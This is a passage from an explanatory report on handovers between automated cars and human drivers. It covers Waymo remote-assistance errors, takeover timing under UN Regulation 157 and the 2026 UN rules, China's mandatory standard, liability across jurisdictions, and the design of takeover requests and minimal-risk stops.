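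In this case the car stopped correctly, and the human agent's answer then led it to commit a violation. This is the remote equivalent of a driver intervening wrongly. Nobody has published how often agents give wrong answers or how often they prevent a mistake by the car, so the case can't show whether remote advice helps on balance.

The school bus case reveals a weakness in the standard safeguard. All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites this case as a reason for doubt. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In this case, the car requested help because it could not determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. The safeguard works for advice about where to drive but much less well for questions about what something means. A better rule for such questions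 might be for the car to stay put whenever its own estimate and the agent's answer disagree, although this would leave more cars standing in the road.

The agent can't have caused all the failures. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. These violations barely appear in the crash statistics because passing a school bus usually ends without a collision, so a car can have a very low crash rate and still repeatedly make a mistake that most people would recognise at once.

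### Would a supervisor make such a car safer?

On the streets where Waymo operates, *q* seems to be low enough that a supervising driver could easily do more harm than good. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is an upper estimate of the car's own failures, because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. If a supervisor prevented 72% of these crashes, the share that drivers avoided on the test track, she would prevent about 0.48 per million miles. If 3% of her wrong interventions ended in an injury crash, the crash rate from the Munich simulator, one wrong intervention every 62,000 miles would cancel the benefit. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene wrongly less than once every five years for her supervision to reduce injury crashes.

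The MIT recordings of Autopilot drivers suggest a much lower crash rate of at most about 1 in 2,900 interventions. Her limit would then be one wrong intervention every 700 miles, or roughly one every three weeks. A careful driver might stay within that limit. So even with a car this good, whether a driver's attention makes it safer depends on how people intervene, which Waymo's record can't show because its cars have no driver.

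Carmakers can't use Waymo's *q* for their Level 3 systems either. Waymo had to build a car that handles every situation in its area or stops safely, while a Level 3 carmaker may leave some of those situations to the person. Waymo's low crash rate strengthens the case for skipping Level 3 for companies that can match it, but it doesn't show that a cheaper car with a weaker emergency stop would be safer without its fallback user.

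The driverless records also contain no takeovers by someone on board. They give no value for *r* or *a*, and they include the risk of stopping in traffic only at city speeds, without separating it from other risks. The stalled cars in San Francisco suggest one situation in which a person on board could have helped with little risk. The cars were already stopped, so she could have taken as long as she needed to look around before driving off. Takeover experiments with a seven-second deadline don't measure how well people do that.

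## How vehicle regulations divide decisions between car and driver

Regulators had to decide which tasks to leave to the person in the car before anyone had good data on how well people do them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out their choices in most detail. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 carmakers have been able to seek approval for speeds of up to 130 km/h. In 2025, 59 countries and other parties applied the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025).

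Under these rules, the active system does all the driving and must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver resumes driving when the car issues a takeover request, which the UN calls a "transition demand".

### Planned and unplanned requests

A planned event is one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the car's route. The car must request a takeover early enough that, if the driver does not respond, it would stop before reaching the exit.

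Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, an approaching ambulance and a load falling from a lorry. As soon as the car detects such an event, it must request a takeover. It must keep driving in the meantime, so if a crate lands just ahead, the car brakes for it as well as requesting a takeover.

Under the regulation, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to respond before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an obstacle blocks the lane before the ten seconds are up, the car has to stop for it by itself.

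### What happens during the ten seconds

The distances below assume the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s², the most it should normally use for this kind of stop.

| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual warning plus a sound or vibration, and turns off films and games on its own screens | 0 m | 0 m |
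| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 67 m | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begins to stop, with hazard lights on | 167 m | 361 m |
| About 14 seconds (60 km/h) or 19 seconds (130 km/h) | Comes to a standstill | about 200 m | about 520 m |

At 130 km/h, a car that doesn't slow down while it waits for the driver to respond must request a takeover at least half a kilometre before a planned exit.

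The car has to choose the safest stopping place it can reach. Carmakers can get approval for speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. A car limited to traffic jams may stop in its lane. The lane-change requirement partly addresses the greater danger of stopping at higher speeds, but some stretches of road, such as some bridges, have no hard shoulder.

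After the stop, the system switches off and stays off until the driver restarts the car. The car may not drive away without the driver's input, so regulators leave rejoining traffic from a standstill to the driver, although most drivers in Karakaya's simulator who had let the car stop rejoined by pulling out into the middle lane.

The car may skip the ten-second wait after a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a burst tyre. The failure of a single sensor does not count as severe unless something else makes it dangerous. In the earlier example, a sensor failed in a slow jam beside an empty hard shoulder, and pulling over at once was much safer than handing over. If the failure leaves the car unable to meet the regulation's requirements, the car must still ask the driver first and wait, so the rule requires the riskier option.

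### Checking that somebody is there

The United Nations regulation distinguishes between an available driver and an attentive one, which is close to the distinction between receptivity and supervision.

While the car drives, the driver only has to be available to take over. She must be in her seat with the belt fastened, and the car must have detected at least two different signs that she is available, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds of warnings it issues a takeover request. It issues the request much sooner if she unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

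A driver who falls asleep immediately after the last positive check could therefore sleep for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 seconds during it and ten more during the request. The rules allow a car to drive for these 55 seconds with nobody ready to take over, and at 130 km/h it would cover about two kilometres. Carmakers may shorten this time by checking more often.

If the driver responds to a takeover request merely by taking hold of the wheel, the system may switch off only if it confirms that she is looking at the road or the mirrors, or that her head is turned towards the driving task. This check prevents a handover to someone whose eyes are still on her phone. It doesn't show that she has understood the situation, and on the test track drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at.

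Other clauses deal with accidental takeovers like those NHTSA found in Tesla crashes. Switching the system off takes a deliberate action, such as a double press, and a knock on the wheel must not be enough to override the steering. If the driver brakes without holding the wheel, the car slows down and issues a takeover request but keeps steering. After a takeover, the car must not switch to a Level 2 mode by itself, so that the driver can't wrongly assume it is still steering.

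### Emergencies and wrong interventions

Regulators leave emergencies to the car. If braking at less than 5 m/s² would no longer prevent a collision, the car must brake harder, at full force if necessary, and it may swerve. It doesn't have to prompt the driver first, and the system continues to drive once the danger has passed.

According to the introduction to the regulation, the driver can override the system "at any time", but there are two exceptions. During an emergency manoeuvre, the car may delay switching the system off until the danger of a collision is over. It may also weaken or ignore the driver's steering, braking or acceleration if it detects that they are about to cause a collision.

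The second exception applies to the crashes in Karakaya's first experiment, in which drivers interrupted a planned stop and pulled out in front of traffic coming from behind. A carmaker could block that movement, but it could not lock the controls for the whole stop, because the driver must be able to end a minimal risk manoeuvre by taking over. The exception lowers *k*, the share of wrong interventions that end in a crash, and leaves most useful interventions possible. But if the sensors detect a vehicle where there is none, the car could block a driver who is steering away from a real danger.

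The exception is also optional, so a carmaker complies with this clause whether or not it prevents the driver from steering into an occupied lane.

### The model of a careful driver

Regulators used human driving as the standard for which collisions an automated car must avoid. Annex 3 of the regulation contains two models of a competent and careful driver, which carmakers and authorities can use as guidance. If the model driver could have prevented a collision in a simulation, the car should prevent it too.

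In the first model, the driver notices that another vehicle is changing lanes once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. Deceleration then rises to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s², over 0.6 seconds. A cut-in counts as dangerous if the vehicles would collide within two seconds.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h and a van at 40 km/h starts to move into its lane, 11 metres ahead. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, so without braking, the car would hit the van in just under two seconds. The gap shrinks by 6.4 metres before the careful driver brakes, by 2.9 metres while her braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres under full braking. The total is 10 metres, so she misses the van by 1 metre, but she would have hit it if she had braked a fifth of a second later.

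If a driver who was reading needs 2.72 seconds to take over, the average in the 2019 meta-analysis, the car hits the van before she touches the brake.

The automated car has to meet a separate rule for cut-ins. It must avoid the collision if, when the van's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line, the time left before impact is greater than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. For the van, this is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. The rule applies only if the van's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. If the van took exactly that long to reach this point, the gap was about 8.5 metres at the start.

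| Who has to brake | Smallest gap that avoids a collision |
|---|---|
| Automated car that just meets the cut-in rule | 8.5 m |
| Careful driver in the first UN model | 10 m |
| Driver who was reading and needs 2.72 seconds | 18.7 m |

In this example, the car must avoid some collisions that the careful driver would not avoid. The regulation's drafters expected this and noted that automated cars may prevent some crashes that are "unpreventable" by human standards.

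The second model describes a driver who anticipates danger and starts by braking gently. The driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 4 m/s² when that is enough, or up to 6 m/s² when it isn't. This is closer to how good drivers avoid emergencies, but the model still covers only three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves out of the way of something stationary, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

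All three mainly test how quickly and how hard a driver brakes, a task that suits a machine. A car could match both model drivers perfectly and still need a person in situations nobody planned for.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules that go well beyond lane keeping and also cover cars without a fallback user. The rules take the form of two instruments with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the automotive cybersecurity supplier AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation No. 185 lets countries recognise each other's approvals, while the global technical regulation is for countries to write into their own law.

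The rules divide automated driving functions into ADSF-1, which need a fallback user, as at Level 3, and ADSF-2, which do not. Before an ADSF-1 system hands over control, it must check that the fallback user is ready. If there is no fallback user, or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

The quality required of that stop matters for Level 3 because one objection to a standby driver is that she gives the carmaker an excuse for a poor one. SAE International proposed guidance in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises. Both classes would have to aim to stop in a safe location, in line with traffic rules, after leaving their operating conditions. If regulators apply this strictly, carmakers will no longer be able to use the fallback user to justify a weaker stop. But because the requirement is only to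 "aim" for a safe location, a car could still comply if it attempted a safe stop and ended up in a live lane.

Under another proposal for guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a car would have to detect and respond to instructions from people directing traffic. An ADSF-1 system could do so by handing control to the fallback user. Without a fallback user, the carmaker could use remote intervention or let the person directing traffic drive the car. The handover gives the person on board a task that suits her, provided the car has recognised that somebody is giving instructions.

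As in Regulation 157, the benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. But authorities will rely less on fixed pass-fail tests and more on the carmaker's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe, and reports from cars on the road, as the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show. For Level 3, this could finally produce figures on ignored takeover requests and crashes after takeovers, if authorities ask for them.

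Neither instrument binds carmakers yet. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect around the end of January 2027. Autonomous Vehicle International had reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. The global technical regulation has no direct legal effect until countries adopt it into national law. Regulation 157 therefore still governs lane-keeping systems. Under an amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), it would stop applying only to systems approved under Regulation 185.

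### China's mandatory standard

China published GB 44721-2026, the final version of its February 2026 draft standard, on 30 July, and it becomes mandatory on 1 July 2027, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. It replaces a recommended standard from 2024 and applies to cars, buses and lorries at Levels 3 and 4, but not to automatic parking.

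China's draft safety standards required Level 3 cars to carry out risk manoeuvres on their own and to record data, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China drafts mandatory safety standards for autonomous driving systems*. The final text covers interaction between car and user, notices to users and remote assistance, among other subjects, according to TechNode. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said the national rules built on the UN draft and added more detailed provisions.

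Chinese and UN regulators seem to agree on the main point, that a Level 3 car must be able to act when its user doesn't. That requirement is a better safeguard than Luo and Dong's advice that drivers stay vigilant. The Chinese standard is broader than UN Regulation 157, which covers only lane keeping on divided roads.

### Who is liable before and after a request

Vehicle regulations govern what a carmaker may sell. National and state laws determine who pays for a crash or faces prosecution, and these laws vary considerably between jurisdictions.

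| | While the car is driving | While the car waits for a takeover | If the person ignores the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | The car's keeper is liable even without fault; the driver is not liable if she used the system properly | The same, but the driver must take over without delay | The driver is at fault and can be liable alongside the keeper |
| United Kingdom, once the new law is fully in force | The user is protected from prosecution for how the car drives | The user is still protected | The protection ends when the time for taking over runs out |
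| Florida | The system counts as the operator under the traffic code | The system is still the operator while it is engaged | The same, but a court could find the person negligent |

In Germany, whoever switches the system on legally remains the driver while the car steers. The Road Traffic Act allows her to turn away from the traffic as long as she stays receptive. She must take over when the system prompts her, and also without a prompt if it is obvious from the circumstances that the system should no longer be driving. An injured person can claim from the keeper, normally through the compulsory insurance, without proving fault. The driver is also liable unless she proves she was not at fault. If a defect in the system caused the crash, the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

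The United Kingdom divides responsibility between car and driver more clearly. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives itself. The full regime has not yet begun, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary of legal terms from many countries. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must compensate the victims of a crash that a listed self-driving car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible.

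Florida has the simplest rule, which treats an engaged automated system as the operator, but it concerns traffic offences and doesn't determine who pays damages. The rule has also had little use with Level 3 cars, since Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot only in California and Nevada. Texas also treats the engaged system as the operator, but generally issues the citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company authorised to run it.

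### Does the duty to take over protect the carmaker?

Critics of Level 3 suspect that the driver is there to take the blame. The carmaker decides when the car requests a takeover, and it has an incentive to request one whenever a situation looks difficult. A driver who takes the wheel and crashes three seconds later can be legally responsible because she was driving, even though drivers' attention and steering took much longer than that to recover in the experiments.

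The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving, and that regulators should not underestimate what they demand of users.

UN Regulation 157 gives carmakers a good defence for the period before the driver takes over, because a takeover request doesn't release the car from any of its duties. The car must keep driving, avoid collisions and stop if the driver doesn't respond. The manufacturer must tell the approval authority which situations trigger a request, so it can't add every difficult junction to the list without the authority's knowledge. The manufacturer also remains responsible for the vehicle's overall safety throughout the system's life. Each car must carry a recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted,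 so a company would find it hard to claim that the driver was in control when the system was driving.

The case for holding the manufacturer responsible is weaker once the driver has taken over. Under an approval rule, the manufacturer is responsible to the authorities, but this doesn't decide who compensates an injured cyclist. A court assessing fault can consider that the driver had only just looked up, but she may have to argue this against recorder data showing her hands on the wheel. The German duty to act on obvious circumstances carries a similar risk, because a hazard that looks obvious in a courtroom may not have been obvious to a driver the law allowed to read.

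Whether the driver's duty to take over also protects other road users depends on what else the car could do. On the fast motorway without a hard shoulder described earlier, handing over was much safer than stopping at once, so the duty does protect them, as its supporters claim, even if it also suits the manufacturer. In the traffic jam beside an empty hard shoulder, the critics are right, because the request makes a crash more likely and a driver who obeys it and crashes has to show that she wasn't at fault.

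## Designing the handover

Regulation 157 sets minimum times for a takeover, but carmakers decide what the request sounds like, how to monitor the driver and how well the emergency stop works. The design should keep the driver informed and able to act if her involvement adds safety, but rely on her less often and filter her inputs if it adds risk.

| Design choice | If the person adds safety | If the person adds risk |
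|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned exit | Early, so that she takes over well | Early, so that the car has time to stop without her |
| Signals | Hard to miss | Hard to miss, but not startling |
| Other activities | Limit them, so that she stays aware | Allow them, and build a car that copes without her |
| Readiness check | Helps her catch up before she drives | Keeps control from someone who isn't ready |
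| Transfer of control | Gradual, to support her | Gradual, to limit her mistakes |
| Overriding the car | Easy | Only after confirmation |
| Stopping safely | A backup if she doesn't respond | The normal response to trouble |

Those who see human attention as a safety advantage and those who see it as a hindrance disagree about whether drivers should do other activities, how overriding the system should work and how soon the car should stop. They recommend much the same design for the rest of the handover, though for different reasons, so a carmaker can get most of it right without settling the dispute.

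### Notice of a planned exit

A car with a planned route can announce an exit minutes ahead. At 130 km/h, a car two minutes from its exit is still 4.3 km away. Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm, so the first message should be a countdown, followed later by the request. Hua and colleagues recommend displaying the time and distance left before the next request, and the reason for it.

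How much the driver needs to be told at the handover depends on how long the car has been driving itself. In the University of Southampton's *We're making driverless cars safer* (2017), Neville Stanton explains that little will have changed after a few minutes, but that after an hour she needs a fuller update. His group also found that continuous feedback, which the university compares to a chatty co-driver, made people more aware of what the car was detecting. This commentary could start with the countdown to the handover, since few people would want it during a film.

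Liang and colleagues propose that the car time its takeover request to allow for the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. One experiment they review tested buffers of three to six seconds, and four was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. By the earlier estimate, about 1% of older drivers who had been reading would take more than ten seconds to act. Adding a four-second buffer to those ten seconds gives 14 seconds' notice, or about 500 metres at 130 km/h.

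### Sight, sound and touch

*Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating cues for drivers who are busy with something else, cites a 2020 study that compared warnings by sight, sound and touch. All three together worked best overall, and a visual warning alone worked worst. Liang and colleagues' review gives average takeover times from a 2019 experiment with similar combinations.

| Signal | Driver on the phone | Driver watching a video |
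|---|---|---|
| Sight | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sight and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Sight, sound and vibration | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

The best combination of signals saves about half a second, or 20 metres at 130 km/h, and adding a third signal to two saves no more time. Individual times varied by about a second either way, so these savings are small by comparison. The better reason to use all three is that a driver may miss any one of them. A driver with headphones may not hear a chime, and one looking at a phone may not see a message on the dashboard, but both will probably feel the seat vibrate.

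Better signals do less to improve driving after the takeover. Hua and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which the design of the display and alerts had no significant effect on acceleration, lane position or how long drivers looked at the road. Vibration, however, was associated with faster responses, quicker lane changes and more frequent mirror checks. In another study, red cabin lighting shortened reaction times but didn't improve takeovers, and may have distracted people. In the earlier inequality, signals mostly raise *r*, the chance of a response, and do little to lower *a*, the crash risk after a takeover.

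Hua and colleagues recommend alerts that build up in stages, such as a visual message followed by a sound. Staged alerts suit takeover requests that give the driver plenty of time, because a loud alarm can startle her into grabbing the wheel. After a sudden fault, the car should use every signal at once.

### What the driver may do in the meantime

In one study that Hua and colleagues cite, every participant did at least two things unrelated to driving while the car drove itself. In another, people who listened to a novel knew far more about the traffic around them when they took over than those who watched TikTok or played a game. Playing a game was the most demanding of the three activities.

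A carmaker could therefore allow audiobooks and ban games, but customers who are only allowed to listen have little reason to pay for Level 3. A ban could also backfire, since some activities keep people awake. One study found that continuing with a task may help drivers maintain awareness over time. Bored drivers would probably pick up their phones anyway, and a car can't pause a phone the way it can pause a film on its own screen.

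Varying the limits on drivers' activities with road conditions makes more sense than fixing them. Hua and colleagues recommend restricting demanding activities in complex traffic. A car could let the driver play a game in a steady traffic jam, then pause it a few minutes before a planned exit. The limits are unnecessary in a car that can always stop safely by itself.

### Checking readiness before releasing control

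A camera and sensors in the steering wheel can detect whether the driver is looking ahead and holding on, but researchers also want to predict how she will take over. Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues describe DeepTake in *Considering human/machine interactions*. This neural network combines data on the driver's body, her current activity and the vehicle with her answers to a questionnaire completed before the drive. It predicts whether she will respond to a request to take over, how quickly, and how well she will drive afterwards. If the predicted takeover time is longer than the car's view of the road ahead allows, the car can warn her to become less absorbed in what she is doing.

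Earlier models predicted takeover time or quality with 61 to 79% accuracy, which Pakdamanian and colleagues consider too low for practical use. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers are not ready, and a check is right 79% of the time for both ready and unready drivers. It would correctly reject about 40 of the unready drivers and miss the other 10. It would also reject about 200 of the 950 ready drivers, so about five out of six rejected drivers could have taken over.

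How much harm these mistakes do depends on what the car does after a rejection. If it keeps driving, slows slightly and repeats the request, 200 mistakes do little harm. If it stops in a motorway lane, they could cause more crashes than the check prevents. The car should therefore apply the check strictly when it has a good place to stop, and accept a less certain result when it doesn't.

Simple measurements are also more dependable. According to Liang and colleagues, steering and pedal sensors are widely validated predictors of takeover time. Eye-tracking cameras are promising but sensitive to lighting and to anything that blocks the view, and wearable sensors pick up a lot of noise.

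### Gradual transfer

A driver's steering takes more than half a minute to settle after a takeover. The car could therefore widen the gap to the vehicle ahead before handing over, then keep making slight corrections to the driver's steering and fade them out over that time.

Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking had fewer front-to-rear crashes than those without it, which is the best evidence for leaving some automation on when the driver takes over. A driver who has just looked up from a film presumably needs that backup more than most drivers do. There is much less evidence for gradually reducing steering assistance.

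Partial transfers have also failed badly, in the Tesla crashes where drivers cancelled only the automatic steering and in Karakaya's simulator, where some drivers could turn the wheel by force but could not use the pedals. A car that transfers control in stages must therefore make it obvious whether the driver or the car is steering, and must never let the driver change lanes without being able to brake or accelerate.

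### Confirming that an input is deliberate

Context helps the car distinguish a deliberate takeover from an accidental knock on the wheel. A driver who turns the wheel three seconds after a takeover request almost certainly means to take over. If she turns it while reading, she may only have knocked it while reaching for her bag. The car can accept a simple action in the first case and require a clearer one, such as a double press, in the second.

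If confirming that the driver means to take over adds half a second, a car at 130 km/h travels another 18 metres. That matters little before a planned exit, but it could determine whether the car hits a crate that the driver has just seen and the sensors missed. A firm push on the brake is hard to mistake for an accidental knock, so the car should respond to it immediately.

The steering filter described earlier does not require a second action from the driver, because the car blocks a movement only if the lane is occupied.

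### Asking or stopping

Handing over makes sense if it is less risky than stopping at once, even after accounting for drivers who don't respond. *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, recommends the stricter rule of avoiding handovers from machine to person, or allowing them only where a bad one will not kill or seriously injure anybody.

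The rule follows from the "Safe System" approach to road safety, which accepts that people make mistakes and tries to prevent those mistakes from being fatal. In practice, the rule would limit handovers to low speeds or simple, predictable traffic. The International Transport Forum concedes that people may drive about as safely as automation at low speeds, which removes part of the reason to automate.

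The Forum wrote this before Level 3 cars were on sale, and it acknowledged that nobody had good data on whether warnings and training could make handovers safe. Later experiments have supported its caution. But applying the rule means judging a handover by its worst possible outcome without comparing it with the alternative. On a fast motorway without a hard shoulder, a bad takeover can be fatal, but so can stopping in the lane. The rule therefore can't determine what a car already on such a road should do, and it works better as a test of where the system should operate at all.

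### A car stopped in a motorway lane

In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) argue that stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe and that the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. They reason from scenarios rather than crash data. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that stopping without analysing the surroundings isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the stop ends well.

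Some arithmetic supports them. Suppose a driver is travelling at 130 km/h when the lorry ahead changes lanes and reveals the stopped car 108 metres, or three seconds, away. If she starts braking after one second at 7.6 m/s², the careful driver's rate in the UN model, she needs 122 metres to stop. Unless she can swerve, she hits the car at about 50 km/h.

The danger lasts as long as the stopped car stays in the lane. If 20 vehicles a minute use the lane, 200 have to avoid the car in ten minutes. The earlier example assumed 50 crashes per 10,000 such stops. With 200 vehicles approaching during each stop, that many crashes would occur if only one driver in 40,000 failed to avoid the car. Clearing the lane in five minutes would halve the risk, so the design should also cover what happens after the stop. Kröger and Brettin found that existing rules barely address this.

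A car with a partial failure may not need to stop straight away. Kröger and Brettin describe research on vehicles that keep driving with restricted abilities, and give the loss of a backup power supply as an example. At 80 km/h, such a car would reach an exit five kilometres away in under four minutes. Losing the main supply as well would put it in serious danger, but the chance of that within four minutes may be much smaller than the risk of standing in a live lane.

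### Roadworks 1,500 metres ahead

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h when it receives a message about roadworks 1,500 metres ahead. It can't drive through them, and at this speed it will reach them in about 41 seconds. Roadworks count as an unplanned event under the rules, so the car has to request a takeover as soon as it detects them. The warning and the request therefore come at the same time.

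| Time | Distance left | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,500 m | Announces the roadworks in words and on the display, pauses the film and requests a takeover |
| 4 s | 1,360 m | Adds vibration and a louder sound |
| 6 s, if she responds | 1,280 m | Checks that she is looking ahead, holding the wheel and acting deliberately, and keeps driving meanwhile |
| 8 s, if she passes the check | 1,210 m | Gives her control and leaves emergency braking on |
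| 15 s, if nobody has taken over | 960 m | Turns on the hazard lights and slows gently to 80 km/h, still requesting a takeover |
| 29 s | 550 m | Starts moving to the hard shoulder |
| 39 s | 330 m | Brakes on the hard shoulder |
| 50 s | 210 m | Stands still |

The table is based on braking at 1 m/s² down to 80 km/h and 2 m/s² on the hard shoulder, with ten seconds for changing lanes. The car could legally begin the stop after ten seconds, but waiting for 15 gives slow drivers a better chance to take over before the stop begins. It also fits Hua and colleagues' view that demanding situations may require 12 to 15 seconds or more. The driver can still take over while the car slows down.

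A driver who takes control after eight seconds and keeps her speed has another 33 seconds before the roadworks, which is almost long enough for her steering to settle. The car could have delayed the request by 27 seconds and still stopped just short of the roadworks by braking at 4 m/s², but the same driver would then have taken control less than seven seconds before the narrow lanes began.

All of this depends on the message, because the car's own sensors cannot see as far as the roadworks. The International Transport Forum's 2017 figures give ranges of about 100 to 150 metres for cameras, 200 for lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and 250 for radar. Even a newer sensor with twice the radar's range would see only a third of the way to the roadworks. The Forum also says that avoiding a crash must never depend on outside communication alone.

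If the message never arrives, a car that first detects the closure at 250 metres will reach it in just under seven seconds. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 163 metres, so the car must start braking within 2.4 seconds, whether or not the driver has responded. With a detection range of 500 metres, it would have about nine seconds before it had to brake. At this speed, the car can wait the usual ten seconds for the driver only if it learns of the roadworks from a source other than its own sensors.

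### A sensor fails without warning

Now suppose the radar and lidar fail at 130 km/h on an open motorway, leaving cameras that see reliably for 100 metres. The car should slow until it can stop within that distance. Allowing half a second for it to react and braking at 4 m/s², its speed *v* has to satisfy

0.5*v* + *v*²/8 = 100

which gives 26 m/s, or about 95 km/h.

| Time | Speed | What the car does |
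|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 130 km/h | Requests a takeover with light, sound and vibration together, gives the reason and starts slowing |
| 5 s | 95 km/h | Holds the speed at which it can stop within its view |
| 10 s, if nobody has taken over | 95 km/h | Turns on the hazard lights and starts moving to the hard shoulder |
| 20 s | 95 km/h | Brakes on the hard shoulder |
| 33 s | 0 km/h | Stands still, about 720 m beyond the point of failure |

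For the first five seconds, the car is driving too fast for the distance it can see. Braking twice as hard would halve that time but make a collision from behind more likely. A driver who takes the average 2.72 seconds to take over would start to act when the car is going about 110 km/h. Nothing on the road would look wrong, so the takeover request should include the reason for it.

The person's role differs between the two timelines. At the roadworks, she has time to prepare and can drive through, which the car can't do. After the sensor failure, the car has to make itself safe before she is likely to be able to help. If there is a hard shoulder, the car may not need her at all. Without one, she becomes valuable again, because she can see further than the remaining cameras and drive on to the next exit.

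### When requests become rare

Suppose a car issues one urgent takeover request every 200 km. Someone who drives 12,000 km a year with the system on gets 60 of them. If the car improves to one request every 6,000 km, that driver gets two. The International Transport Forum notes that when pilots rarely have to take over, aviation regulators call the effect on them "automation addiction", and that nobody knows how strongly it will affect ordinary drivers, who differ much more in skill and training.

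Hua and colleagues recommend driving manually from time to time and practising takeovers in safe or simulated conditions. Practising on the road can itself cause crashes. If drivers practise monthly and crash in 2 of every 10,000 practice takeovers, the drills add 24 crashes a year per 10,000 drivers. If each driver also faces two real takeovers a year, with 10 crashes per 10,000 takeovers, those cause only 20 crashes, so the drills would cause more crashes than they could prevent. With 60 real requests a year, the drills could prevent more crashes than they cause, but drivers would already be getting plenty of practice. Simulated practice avoids this risk, and planned exits add none because they happen anyway, although neither fully prepares a driver for a sudden fault.

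The risk of stopping, *s*, should fall as cars become able to reach a lay-by or continue slowly to the next exit, while *a* may rise because the driver is out of practice. A sensible design for such a car would offer her control without depending on her response. Near the end of its approved stretch, the car could tell her that it will park at the next service area unless she would like to drive. It would then park there even if she were asleep.

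That only works if the car can always reach a safe place. If a bridge has nowhere to stop, someone must be ready to take over before the car drives onto it, or the car must take another route.

Kröger and Brettin think that, at least in the early years, outside help will be indispensable for getting a car going again after it stops by itself. They expect remote operators to make mistakes because the operators face a sudden, complicated task after long periods with little to do. A person on board has no deadline after a stop, but most drivers in the Munich simulator then pulled out into the middle lane, so the car should show her when that lane is free.
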